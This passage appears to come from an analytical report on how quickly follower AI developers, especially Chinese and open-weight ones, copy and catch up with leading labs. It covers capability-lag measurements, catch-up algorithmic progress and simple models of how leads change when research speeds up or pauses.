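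DeepMind's Chinchilla method of dividing compute between model size and data also helped more at larger scale. The researchers estimate that these two advances account for 88% of the gains from better algorithms up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other changes they tested, such as better ways of recording word order, helped about equally at every size.

A poorer rival gains less from copying a technique that works better at larger budgets. Suppose a technique doubles the value of a budget of 1 unit, and this multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in the budget. A leader with 100 units then gets an eightfold gain, while a follower with 1 unit gets a twofold gain.

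| | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the technique | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Only the leader has it | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Both have it | 800 | 2 | 400 |

Here effective compute means the compute the old method would have needed to get the same result. Copying halves the leader's advantage, but the follower still ends up further behind than before anyone found the technique. If the technique gave an eightfold gain at every scale, copying would bring the ratio back to 100.

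A poorer rival may also fail to recognise such a technique. It might hear a rumour, test the idea on a small model, see little improvement and give up. In the earlier search example, this would mean that its tests sometimes reject the one candidate that works.

Copying many small improvements can also yield less than their separate gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, the total gain on small models was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

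The evidence that big advances favour big budgets is still thin. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation far beyond the models the team trained. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might do better with similar effort. Mertens and colleagues tested whether each extra unit of compute became more productive between 2022 and 2025, as it should have if new techniques favoured large budgets. They estimated an increase, but it wasn't statistically significant.

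### Whether a poorer rival ever catches up

Even without scale-dependent techniques, a leader whose budget grows faster will keep increasing its advantage in compute. Whether that produces a lasting gap in capability depends on how one measures capability, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that if a measure has a maximum, both sides approach it and the gap disappears. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows even more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, and log log C itself grows extremely slowly. If the measure grows in proportion to log C, the gap widens forever.

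Suppose two models each get 10% of the steps in a task wrong. The leader cuts its error rate tenfold every two years and the follower does so every four years. After four years the leader gets 99.9% of steps right and the follower 99%. After eight years the follower is only a tenth of a percentage point behind. But on a task with 1,000 steps, where any mistake means failure, the leader would succeed 99% of the time and the follower 37%.

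Both descriptions are correct. A customer who wants short answers that a person will check would hardly notice the difference, but a developer that wants AI systems to work alone for weeks would care a great deal. Automated AI research is closer to the second case.

### Data

Followers who copy a technique for choosing good training data still need the data itself, but they can often get it elsewhere. A lot of it comes from the public web, and researchers sometimes publish whole training sets. Gundlach and colleagues describe one such dataset, DCLM, whose creators claimed that it made training ten times as efficient. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

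Data for later stages of training is harder to find. To train reasoning models, a developer needs many problems whose answers a computer can check. To train agents, it needs practice environments, such as software projects with tests. A follower can build these, but that takes time and skilled people.

Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop a follower than a shortage of chips, as long as the leader or another strong developer keeps selling access to its models. If that access ends, a follower that relied on distillation has no data pipeline of its own.

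### Skill that nobody has written down

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a technique that was hard to copy even though the idea was public and the equipment was cheap. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser it had first operated in secret two years earlier. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes his interviews with members of all seven.

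The equipment cost roughly £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Some scientists tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and they failed. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work, and they gave up without finding out why.

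In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor (a device that stores electric charge). Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would know to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

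Experts also passed on requirements that turned out not to matter. One laboratory thought it had to machine its electrodes very precisely, which proved impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

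The laboratories answered visitors' questions but protected their knowledge by volunteering nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the crucial detail. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

A lack of tacit knowledge can cause much longer delays. Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, but nobody in the West successfully repeated the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

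Software should be easier to copy than a laser, because working code includes every setting, even those whose importance its author never noticed. Collins himself thought that a new experimental field was unusually good for showing the effects of tacit knowledge. But a follower with only a paper or a rumour can still fail because of one setting.

Gundlach and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained transformers with stochastic gradient descent, an older method of adjusting a model's parameters. They found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 examples. Researchers had long thought this method was inherently worse for transformers than Adam, a newer one, until a team in 2025 found settings that nearly closed the gap.

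A published recipe can also be wrong. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into extra data. They had misjudged the balance, partly because they had experimented with small models. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the advice two years later. A rival that followed the 2020 recipe would have wasted more compute the larger its budget was.

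### Why a copier needs research of its own

A company can reduce these difficulties by employing people who already do similar work. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Earlier studies had found that firms with their own R&D made better use of publicly available information.

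Cohen and Levinthal draw part of their argument from psychology. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. They extend the idea to organisations, where one well-informed person isn't enough. Colleagues need the background to understand what that person tells them, and someone has to know which team could use the information.

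This makes copying more expensive than the cost of reproducing a single technique suggests. A follower has to keep paying researchers between copied techniques, or it may not understand the next one. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm which doesn't invest in a field early may lose the chance to develop the ability later. Some of the research compute that Z.ai used outside final training runs may have built this ability, even if it produced no new techniques.

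DeepSeek's work on reasoning models fits the argument. Its staff could make sense of the o1-preview launch because they already had their own reinforcement learning method. A company that had never tried reinforcement learning on language models would have learned less from the launch.

The general evidence has a weakness, since firms that do a lot of research may also have better staff and managers, who would help them use outside knowledge even without the research. A rich follower can also hire a whole experienced team instead of spending years training one. Lack of skill therefore seems more likely to delay a well-funded AI developer than to stop it.

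### Whether AI agents can supply the skill

AI agents could lower this barrier if they can turn a description of a technique into working code. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%.

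*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to copying a rival. Programmers had been competing in public to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The researchers gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agents struggled even when they had the recipe, a detailed description of the improvement.

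Those agents are now far out of date. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases studied. A further run on one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

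Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and open-ended research is harder than copying. A copier knows roughly what result to expect, so it can reject an attempt that falls short and tell the agent to try again. Agents that can do the engineering but lack research judgement should therefore help followers more with copying than with making new discoveries.

A follower that uses AI agents still needs absorptive capacity. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, judging the agents' work took people who knew the subject well, and a follower without such people might have accepted it. Agents can make many more attempts than Collins's physicists could, but each attempt to train a large model uses chips, which may be what the follower lacks most.

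## How long leads in AI have lasted

How far a follower is behind the leader depends on what it can copy, what it has to work out for itself and how many chips it has. Outsiders can't observe most of this, but they can test the models each side releases and calculate how long ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now.

### How researchers measure a lag

To express a lag in months, researchers need one scale for old and new models. No single test provides it, because models can go from failing most of a test to passing nearly all of it within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines more than 50 tests. It gives each model a capability c, and each test a difficulty d and a slope s, and predicts the model's score as:

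score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The larger s is, the more sharply the test separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it doesn't need every model's result on every test. Each update can shift earlier scores slightly.

Epoch AI uses the index to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. For each day, it takes the highest score an open model has reached so far and finds the last date on which no model had scored higher. The lead is the time between that date and the day being measured.

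For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was 153 days behind on its first day. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and by 28 May it had reached 191 days.

The result also depends on what counts as catching up, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It treats an open model as level with an earlier leading model if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this rule, which favors the open model, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

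### Open-weight models

Epoch AI earlier found that open models lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. The newer figures are four months and 8 points. This increase isn't good evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the earlier average covers nearly three years and the newer one only five months.

The gap in points gives a rough check on the lag in months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress, closer to the stricter estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four.

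Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the lag on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technical person with little security training, and the eight hardest call for ten years' experience. In the second, each model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

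GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on its tests had shrunk.

AISI trusts its results on long attacks less than those on short tasks because it has fewer long attacks to test with. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The July result doesn't predict whether followers will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April.

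Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes two later estimates. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. In September, Epoch AI published a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. Few developers are likely to have trained their models for that test, so such training is less likely to explain the result.

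### How often the top place changes hands

Epoch AI has also recorded which model had the highest ECI score at each point since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Companies have led for longer than individual models because they have sometimes replaced their own leading model before a rival overtook it. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. From April to October 2025, the top place passed from o3 to o3-pro and then to GPT-5, which gave OpenAI at least another 174 days in the lead.

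Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. A company can therefore lose the top place without any real change in who has the better model. The count also leaves out how far ahead each leader was.

GPT-4's long period as the best available model ended when several companies had learned to build models of that class. That period understates how long OpenAI was ahead, because OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training about seven months before releasing it. Roughly a year and a half passed between the end of that training and the launch of a better rival, Claude 3 Opus, though some of that time was due to Anthropic's delay in releasing Opus.

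Recent leads may be growing in index points, even if they are still short in days. Globaïa, a site that charts Epoch AI's index scores, lists a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 161 for Fable 5 in June. If later updates of the index confirm the figure, the top score rose 13 points in five months, more than twice its usual pace. A follower that kept to its own earlier pace would have fallen further behind.

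### The gap between China and the United States

Until July 2026, American officials and AI companies took comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking run by Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the usual estimate of a 6-to-8-month gap no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

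Estimates of K3's lag vary several-fold depending on the test.

| Basis of the estimate | K3's lag behind American models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI, from early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Cyber tests by the British and American governments | About 6 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | More than 7 months |

The first two estimates come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), who also notes that K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older, on FrontierMath. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire infers the cyber figure from the government tests.

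These figures can all be right, because K3 is better at some things than others. It is strong at short coding problems and at agent tasks, which are carried out in several steps, and tests of these make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's own announcement listed results on 35 tests, including 20 on coding and agents, but none on cyber skills and little on advanced mathematics.

The government tests covered one of these omissions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. One test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser and scored how far a model got towards exploiting each. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while K3 couldn't reach the hardest levels, according to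 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would fit, since American companies try to block cyber requests and a follower can't train on answers it never gets. But K3 could also have had less training in cyber work.

Assessments of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, differed even more. DeepSeek presented it as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were 11 and 7 weeks old. CAISI, which also ran private tests, judged it closer to GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did much worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

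The method used to estimate the lag makes a smaller difference. The estimates for K3 on the two indexes come from comparing it with the American models that score just above and below it. When scaling01 instead drew trend lines through each country's best models, the lag rose from about 1.5 months to 2.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and from 5.3 to 6.1 on the ECI. Trend lines smooth out the gaps between releases, but they also hide a sudden improvement, if K3 is one.

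The best estimate of the lead in broad capability in 2026 is probably four to eight months. Estimates below three months mostly come from product-like tasks or the follower's own tests.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills was shorter than in 2025, while CAISI thought the overall gap was widening. Trend lines drawn by scaling01 show China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

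### How long catching up takes

These lags measure something different from catch-up time, which scaling01 estimated by projecting when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. If Moonshot and Z.ai keep improving at their recent rates, both will match it in late December, almost nine months after the announcement. The trend for China's best models as a group gives an estimate of 11 months.

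On the day of that announcement, Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9 on the ECI. Exactly eight months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150. American developers therefore took about eight months to get from GLM-5.1's level to Mythos Preview's, and Chinese developers would take 9 to 11 months to make the same gain. If copying were the main influence on their speed, they should need less time than the leader did. Perhaps a shortage of compute cancels out the time they save by copying.

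This evidence is weak because it rests on a forecast and because Mythos Preview has no official ECI score. Anthropic published a result on its own version of the index, and scaling01 converted that result to an ECI score of 161, with a range of 158 to 166.

### The falling cost of a level already reached

Followers can keep up partly because matching a score that someone has already achieved takes less training compute over time. This fall in compute is called *catch-up algorithmic progress*. Developers at the frontier use both new techniques and more compute to raise the highest score anyone has achieved. Catch-up progress can be fast even when the frontier is moving slowly.

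The best-known estimate, a fall of about threefold a year, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better techniques as increasing the effective size of N and D each year. If a year's progress multiplies effective N by e^g and effective D by e^h, a developer can reach the same loss with e^(g + h) times less compute, because training compute is proportional to N × D. If the compute needed falls threefold in a year, g + h is about 1.1.

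Later estimates are much higher. One comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

| Source | What must stay the same | Fall in compute per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data for 2012–2023 | Performance after the first stage of training | About 3 times | 8 months |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | Capability | Several times, possibly 10 or more | Under 4 months at 10 times |
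| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), data for 2023–2025 | Capability after all training | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

The threefold figure has other support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues, who looked at how fast the price of using open models fell and removed the part due to cheaper hardware.

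MIRI's figure is higher, probably mainly because it includes later stages of training. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's score on mathematics and coding tests while adding little to its total training compute, and developers began using it heavily just after Ho and colleagues' data ended.

The MIRI researcher also fitted the trend to the models that reached each level with the least compute. Some of those may have been distilled from larger models, whose training compute isn't counted. Others may owe their scores partly to training on similar questions or on the test questions themselves. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thought this overstated algorithmic progress.

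Even the middle estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain results nearly tenfold. It also suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data rather than new algorithms.

How long a chip shortage should delay a follower depends heavily on the rate used. The elevenfold shortage that Anthropic cites for China implies a delay of more than two years at threefold a year, but only 12 months at tenfold and 7 months at sixtyfold. Only the 7-month delay is close to the lags researchers observe.

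Treating this as confirmation of MIRI's upper figure is partly circular. Followers are among the developers that train efficient models, so their success in keeping up is part of why the estimate is high. The shortage may also be much smaller than elevenfold for any single training run.

### Why a fast fall doesn't prove copying

Even without learning anything from a rival, a developer can reach an old level of capability with less compute. OpenAI built on its own work to train gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, with about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The newer model scored 15 points higher on the ECI.

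DeepSeek's progress is harder to explain. Its V3.2 model, from December 2025, scored 13 points more than V3 had a year earlier, with only about 27% more training compute. DeepSeek had already gained 9 of those points by May 2025 with an updated version of R1, and it seems to have developed much of R1's training method itself. The improvement could have come from DeepSeek's own discoveries, published techniques, better data and text written by other companies' models, and the compute figures don't show how much each contributed.

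To show that copying made models cheaper, researchers would need to know what the follower learned, when it did so, and how it would have done without copying. A cheaper model is some evidence of copying if it appears soon after a secret technique leaks and uses that technique in an unusual form. A smooth trend across dozens of models is much weaker evidence, since it would look similar if every company were learning from published research.

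### What lags leave out

Lags have the same problem, because a six-month lag can have very different causes. One follower might get each technique six months late but have as many chips as the leader. Another might find each technique when the leader does, then need six more months because it has fewer chips. A third might have a weak research team and depend on distilling the leader's products. Better security would slow the first much more than the second, while the third would suffer most if the leader stopped selling access.

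Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview could help separate these causes. If Chinese developers matched it after the usual delay without access to its answers, distillation would look less important. But Anthropic complicated the comparison in June by releasing Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

Public tests can also make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months. Private tests can overstate the gap, though, when testers use a hosting company that runs an open model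 badly.

The models a developer sells may no longer be its best, which is a growing problem. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it, and most customers never got access. Epoch AI can include a model in its index only if enough public test results exist.

The lead in development time equals the lag between releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If a follower released an equal model four months after the leader, but the leader had held its model back for three months and the follower for one, the leader was six months ahead in development.

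A leader's private progress may not affect the measured lag, even if it is publicly known. K2.6's lag depended on when American models passed its score of 151.6, so a score of 161 for Mythos Preview did not change it. The capability gap in late April 2026 was wider with Mythos Preview included, if scaling01's conversion is right. K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the best released model, and 9.4 points behind Mythos Preview.

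The same thing happens with released models when the leader has just made a jump. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, because it equalled GPT-5.4. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5, released the same month, scored 60.

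## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as research speeds up

Researchers measured these lags while the frontier was rising at a fairly steady pace. If AI systems take over more of the research and the pace picks up, a six-month lag could shrink to two months or grow until no follower can close it. People have used simple models to argue for both outcomes.

### Hoarded ideas and shared ideas

Kokotajlo modeled how a leading project could pull away by hoarding ideas. In his model, several projects discover ideas, and each either hoards an idea or lets everyone use it. A project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. He originally thought that a project with a lead of between about four months and three years had a reasonable chance of keeping it for several years while research sped up.

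A few months after publishing the argument, he noticed that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. He explains the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each adds 10% to its stock every month. After a little over seven months, the leader has 400 ideas and the follower has 200. The gap has doubled from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still seven months behind.

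Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on the ramp to a highway. The distance between them grows, but if the second car starts three seconds later, it stays three seconds behind. This is true even if growth isn't exponential. If ideas become harder to find, both cars accelerate less, and the second still passes each point three seconds after the first. But the cars have to be identical, so a follower with fewer chips would fall further behind in time as well.

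Kokotajlo then supposes that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from discoveries that everyone can use. He likens these to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and gains 100 a year, which makes its lead one year. Research then speeds up tenfold. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public, while the follower gains the same 900 and finds 50 of its own. A year later the leader is 150 ideas ahead, but at its new pace it gains 150 ideas in 55 days. Its lead has grown by half in ideas and shrunk from a year to less than two months in time.

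Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He wrote that if most progress is public, keeping a three-year lead while research speeds up is almost as hard as it would have been in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one.

The correction doesn't show that the leader becomes weaker relative to the follower, since the leader ends up with a larger advantage in ideas in the example. One reader asked whether the power to dominate others would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". The 90% figure was only an illustration. Leading AI developers have largely stopped publishing their main advances, so the wind is probably weaker than when he wrote the post.

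### A follower that copies part of the gap

In Kokotajlo's example the public ideas help both projects equally. But a follower also copies from the leader, and it has more to copy when it is further behind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the follower two sources of progress:

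follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. The copying term covers every channel, from published papers to theft.

If the leader moves at a constant speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month. It shrinks when it is wide, because the follower then has a lot to copy, and grows when it is narrow. It settles where the change is zero:

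resting gap = (v − a)/δ

Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower's own research adds 2, and copying closes 13.3% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 8/0.133, or 60 points. The follower then gains 8 points a month from copying and 2 from its own research, so it stays six months behind the leader.

If the leader's speed doubles to 20 points a month and nothing else changes, the gap grows until it settles at 135 points, but the lead in time rises only to 6.75 months. If the follower's own research speed doubles too, the gap settles at 120 points and the lead stays at six months.

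Dividing the resting gap by v gives the lead in time, (1 − a/v)/δ, which can never exceed 1/δ. In the example, that limit is 7.5 months, however fast the leader goes. The model therefore supports the claim that diffusion keeps a lead bounded only for the lead in time, because the capability gap can grow without limit as the leader speeds up.

The leader can slow down without losing its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. At 5 points a month, its lead would settle at 22.5 points. If it slowed to less than 2 points a month, the follower would eventually overtake it.

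### Why a six-month lead can buy a longer halt

When the leader halts, v is zero and the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. After t months it is:

gap after t months = (G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to draw level:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

In the example, that is ln(1 + 8/2)/0.133, or about 12 months. So a leader six months ahead could stop for about a year before losing its lead.

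| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 points | 10 points a month |
| 3 | 35 points | 6.7 points a month |
| 6 | 19 points | 4.5 points a month |
| 9 | 8 points | 3.0 points a month |
| 12 | About 0 | 2.0 points a month |

The follower would take longer to catch up than the six months it would need at a steady 10 points a month. Most of that speed came from copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes, so it has to close the last part of the gap mainly with its own research.

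*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo), gives a similar reason for slowing American developers even if China won't do the same. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, so they would slow down too.

If the leader halts, the follower doesn't always take longer than the lead to catch up. In the earlier example of three measures, the follower was eight months behind but could draw level in four, because it could gain points twice as fast as the leader had. In Gan's formula, by contrast, the follower was only keeping pace with the leader before the halt.

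The catch-up time of about twelve months is also an assumption. Gan took it, along with a lead of four to eight months, from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much copying those figures would require. Copying has to supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, 80% with a six-month lead, and 58% with an eight-month lead. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says nobody measured these shares.

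Gan's full version, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research, fits the same six and twelve months with δ at 10.6% a month. In that fit, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower would reach that pace with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

That seems too low for China. Anthropic cites an estimate that American developers have 11 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Under the same square-root rule, a Chinese follower's own research would run at about 30% of the leader's pace. DeepSeek's independent work on reasoning models also suggests that a follower can do a lot of its own research. When Gan raises the follower's own research to 27% of the leader's pace and keeps the six-month lead, the catch-up time falls to 9.1 months. A follower with as much compute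 as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing.

None of this has been tested, because no leading developer has stopped for long enough. The estimate that Chinese developers will match Mythos Preview in 9 to 11 months isn't a test either, because it extends trends from a period when American developers kept producing new things to copy.

A halt also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Suppose both countries pause, with compute doubling every six months, and the follower later breaks the agreement in secret. In Gan's calibration, the follower would take 12 months to catch up if it began at once, 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The capability gap is the same in each case, but a follower that starts later has more chips to close it with.

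### When the leader keeps accelerating

Gan's formula for the resting gap assumes that the leader moves at a constant speed. The calculation below, which is not in his paper, applies his copying term to a leader that keeps accelerating.

Suppose the leader's capability L grows at a rate g each month, so that its speed in points grows at the same rate. To keep things simple, suppose the follower's own research is negligible. Its capability F then rises by δ(L − F) a month. The ratio between the two settles down once the follower also grows at rate g:

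δ(L − F) = gF, so L/F = 1 + g/δ

The lead in time is how long the leader took to grow by that factor:

lead in time = ln(1 + g/δ)/g

The table uses 0.133 for δ, the value that fits a six-month lead and a twelve-month halt in the constant-speed model.

| Growth rate g | Time for the leader's capability to double | Lead in time | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
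| 0.05 | 13.9 months | 6.4 months | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 months | 5.6 months | 1.75 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 months | 4.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 months | 3.1 months | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.7 months | 2.1 months | 8.5 |

Raising the growth rate g from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lead from 5.6 months to 3.1, but it raises the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's from 1.75 to 4.8. Someone who watched only release dates would conclude that the follower was catching up. Most of the increase in the ratio would happen within three months of the jump in growth rate, by which time the ratio would have reached 3.8.

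A follower that does substantial research of its own does better. If it could grow half as fast as the leader without copying anything, the ratio at g = 0.5 would be 2.9 instead of 4.8, and the lead would be 2.1 months. This is closer to what Arbel and Tokson expect once rivals' systems enter the same cycle of self-improvement.

These results depend on the scale used for capability. A ratio makes sense for something like effective compute but makes little sense for the ECI, where 160 points doesn't mean twice the capability of 80. The ECI behaves more like a logarithm of effective compute.

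The model's results also depend on the scale used to measure the gap that copying closes. If a follower closes 13.3% of the gap on a logarithmic scale each month, the leader's lead in time settles at 1/δ, or 7.5 months, at every growth rate. The leader's multiple then rises from 2.1 at g = 0.1 to 43 at g = 0.5. Nobody has measured which version of the model is closer to the truth. Faster research widens the capability gap in both versions unless copying speeds up too, but it shrinks the lead in time in only one, so the claim about time is less secure.

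### Whether copying would speed up as well

On the original scale, the leader's multiple depends only on g/δ, so what matters is how fast research accelerates compared with copying.

| What changes | g | δ | Lead in time | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.133 | 5.6 months | 1.75 |
| Growth speeds up fivefold and copying doesn't | 0.5 | 0.133 | 3.1 months | 4.8 |
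| Copying speeds up fivefold too | 0.5 | 0.665 | 1.1 months | 1.75 |
| Growth speeds up and secrecy halves copying | 0.5 | 0.067 | 4.3 months | 8.5 |
| Growth speeds up and secrecy cuts copying by three quarters | 0.5 | 0.033 | 5.6 months | 16 |

If copying keeps up with research, the follower stays just as close in capability and gets much closer in time. To keep its original lead in time, the leader has to stop about three quarters of the copying.

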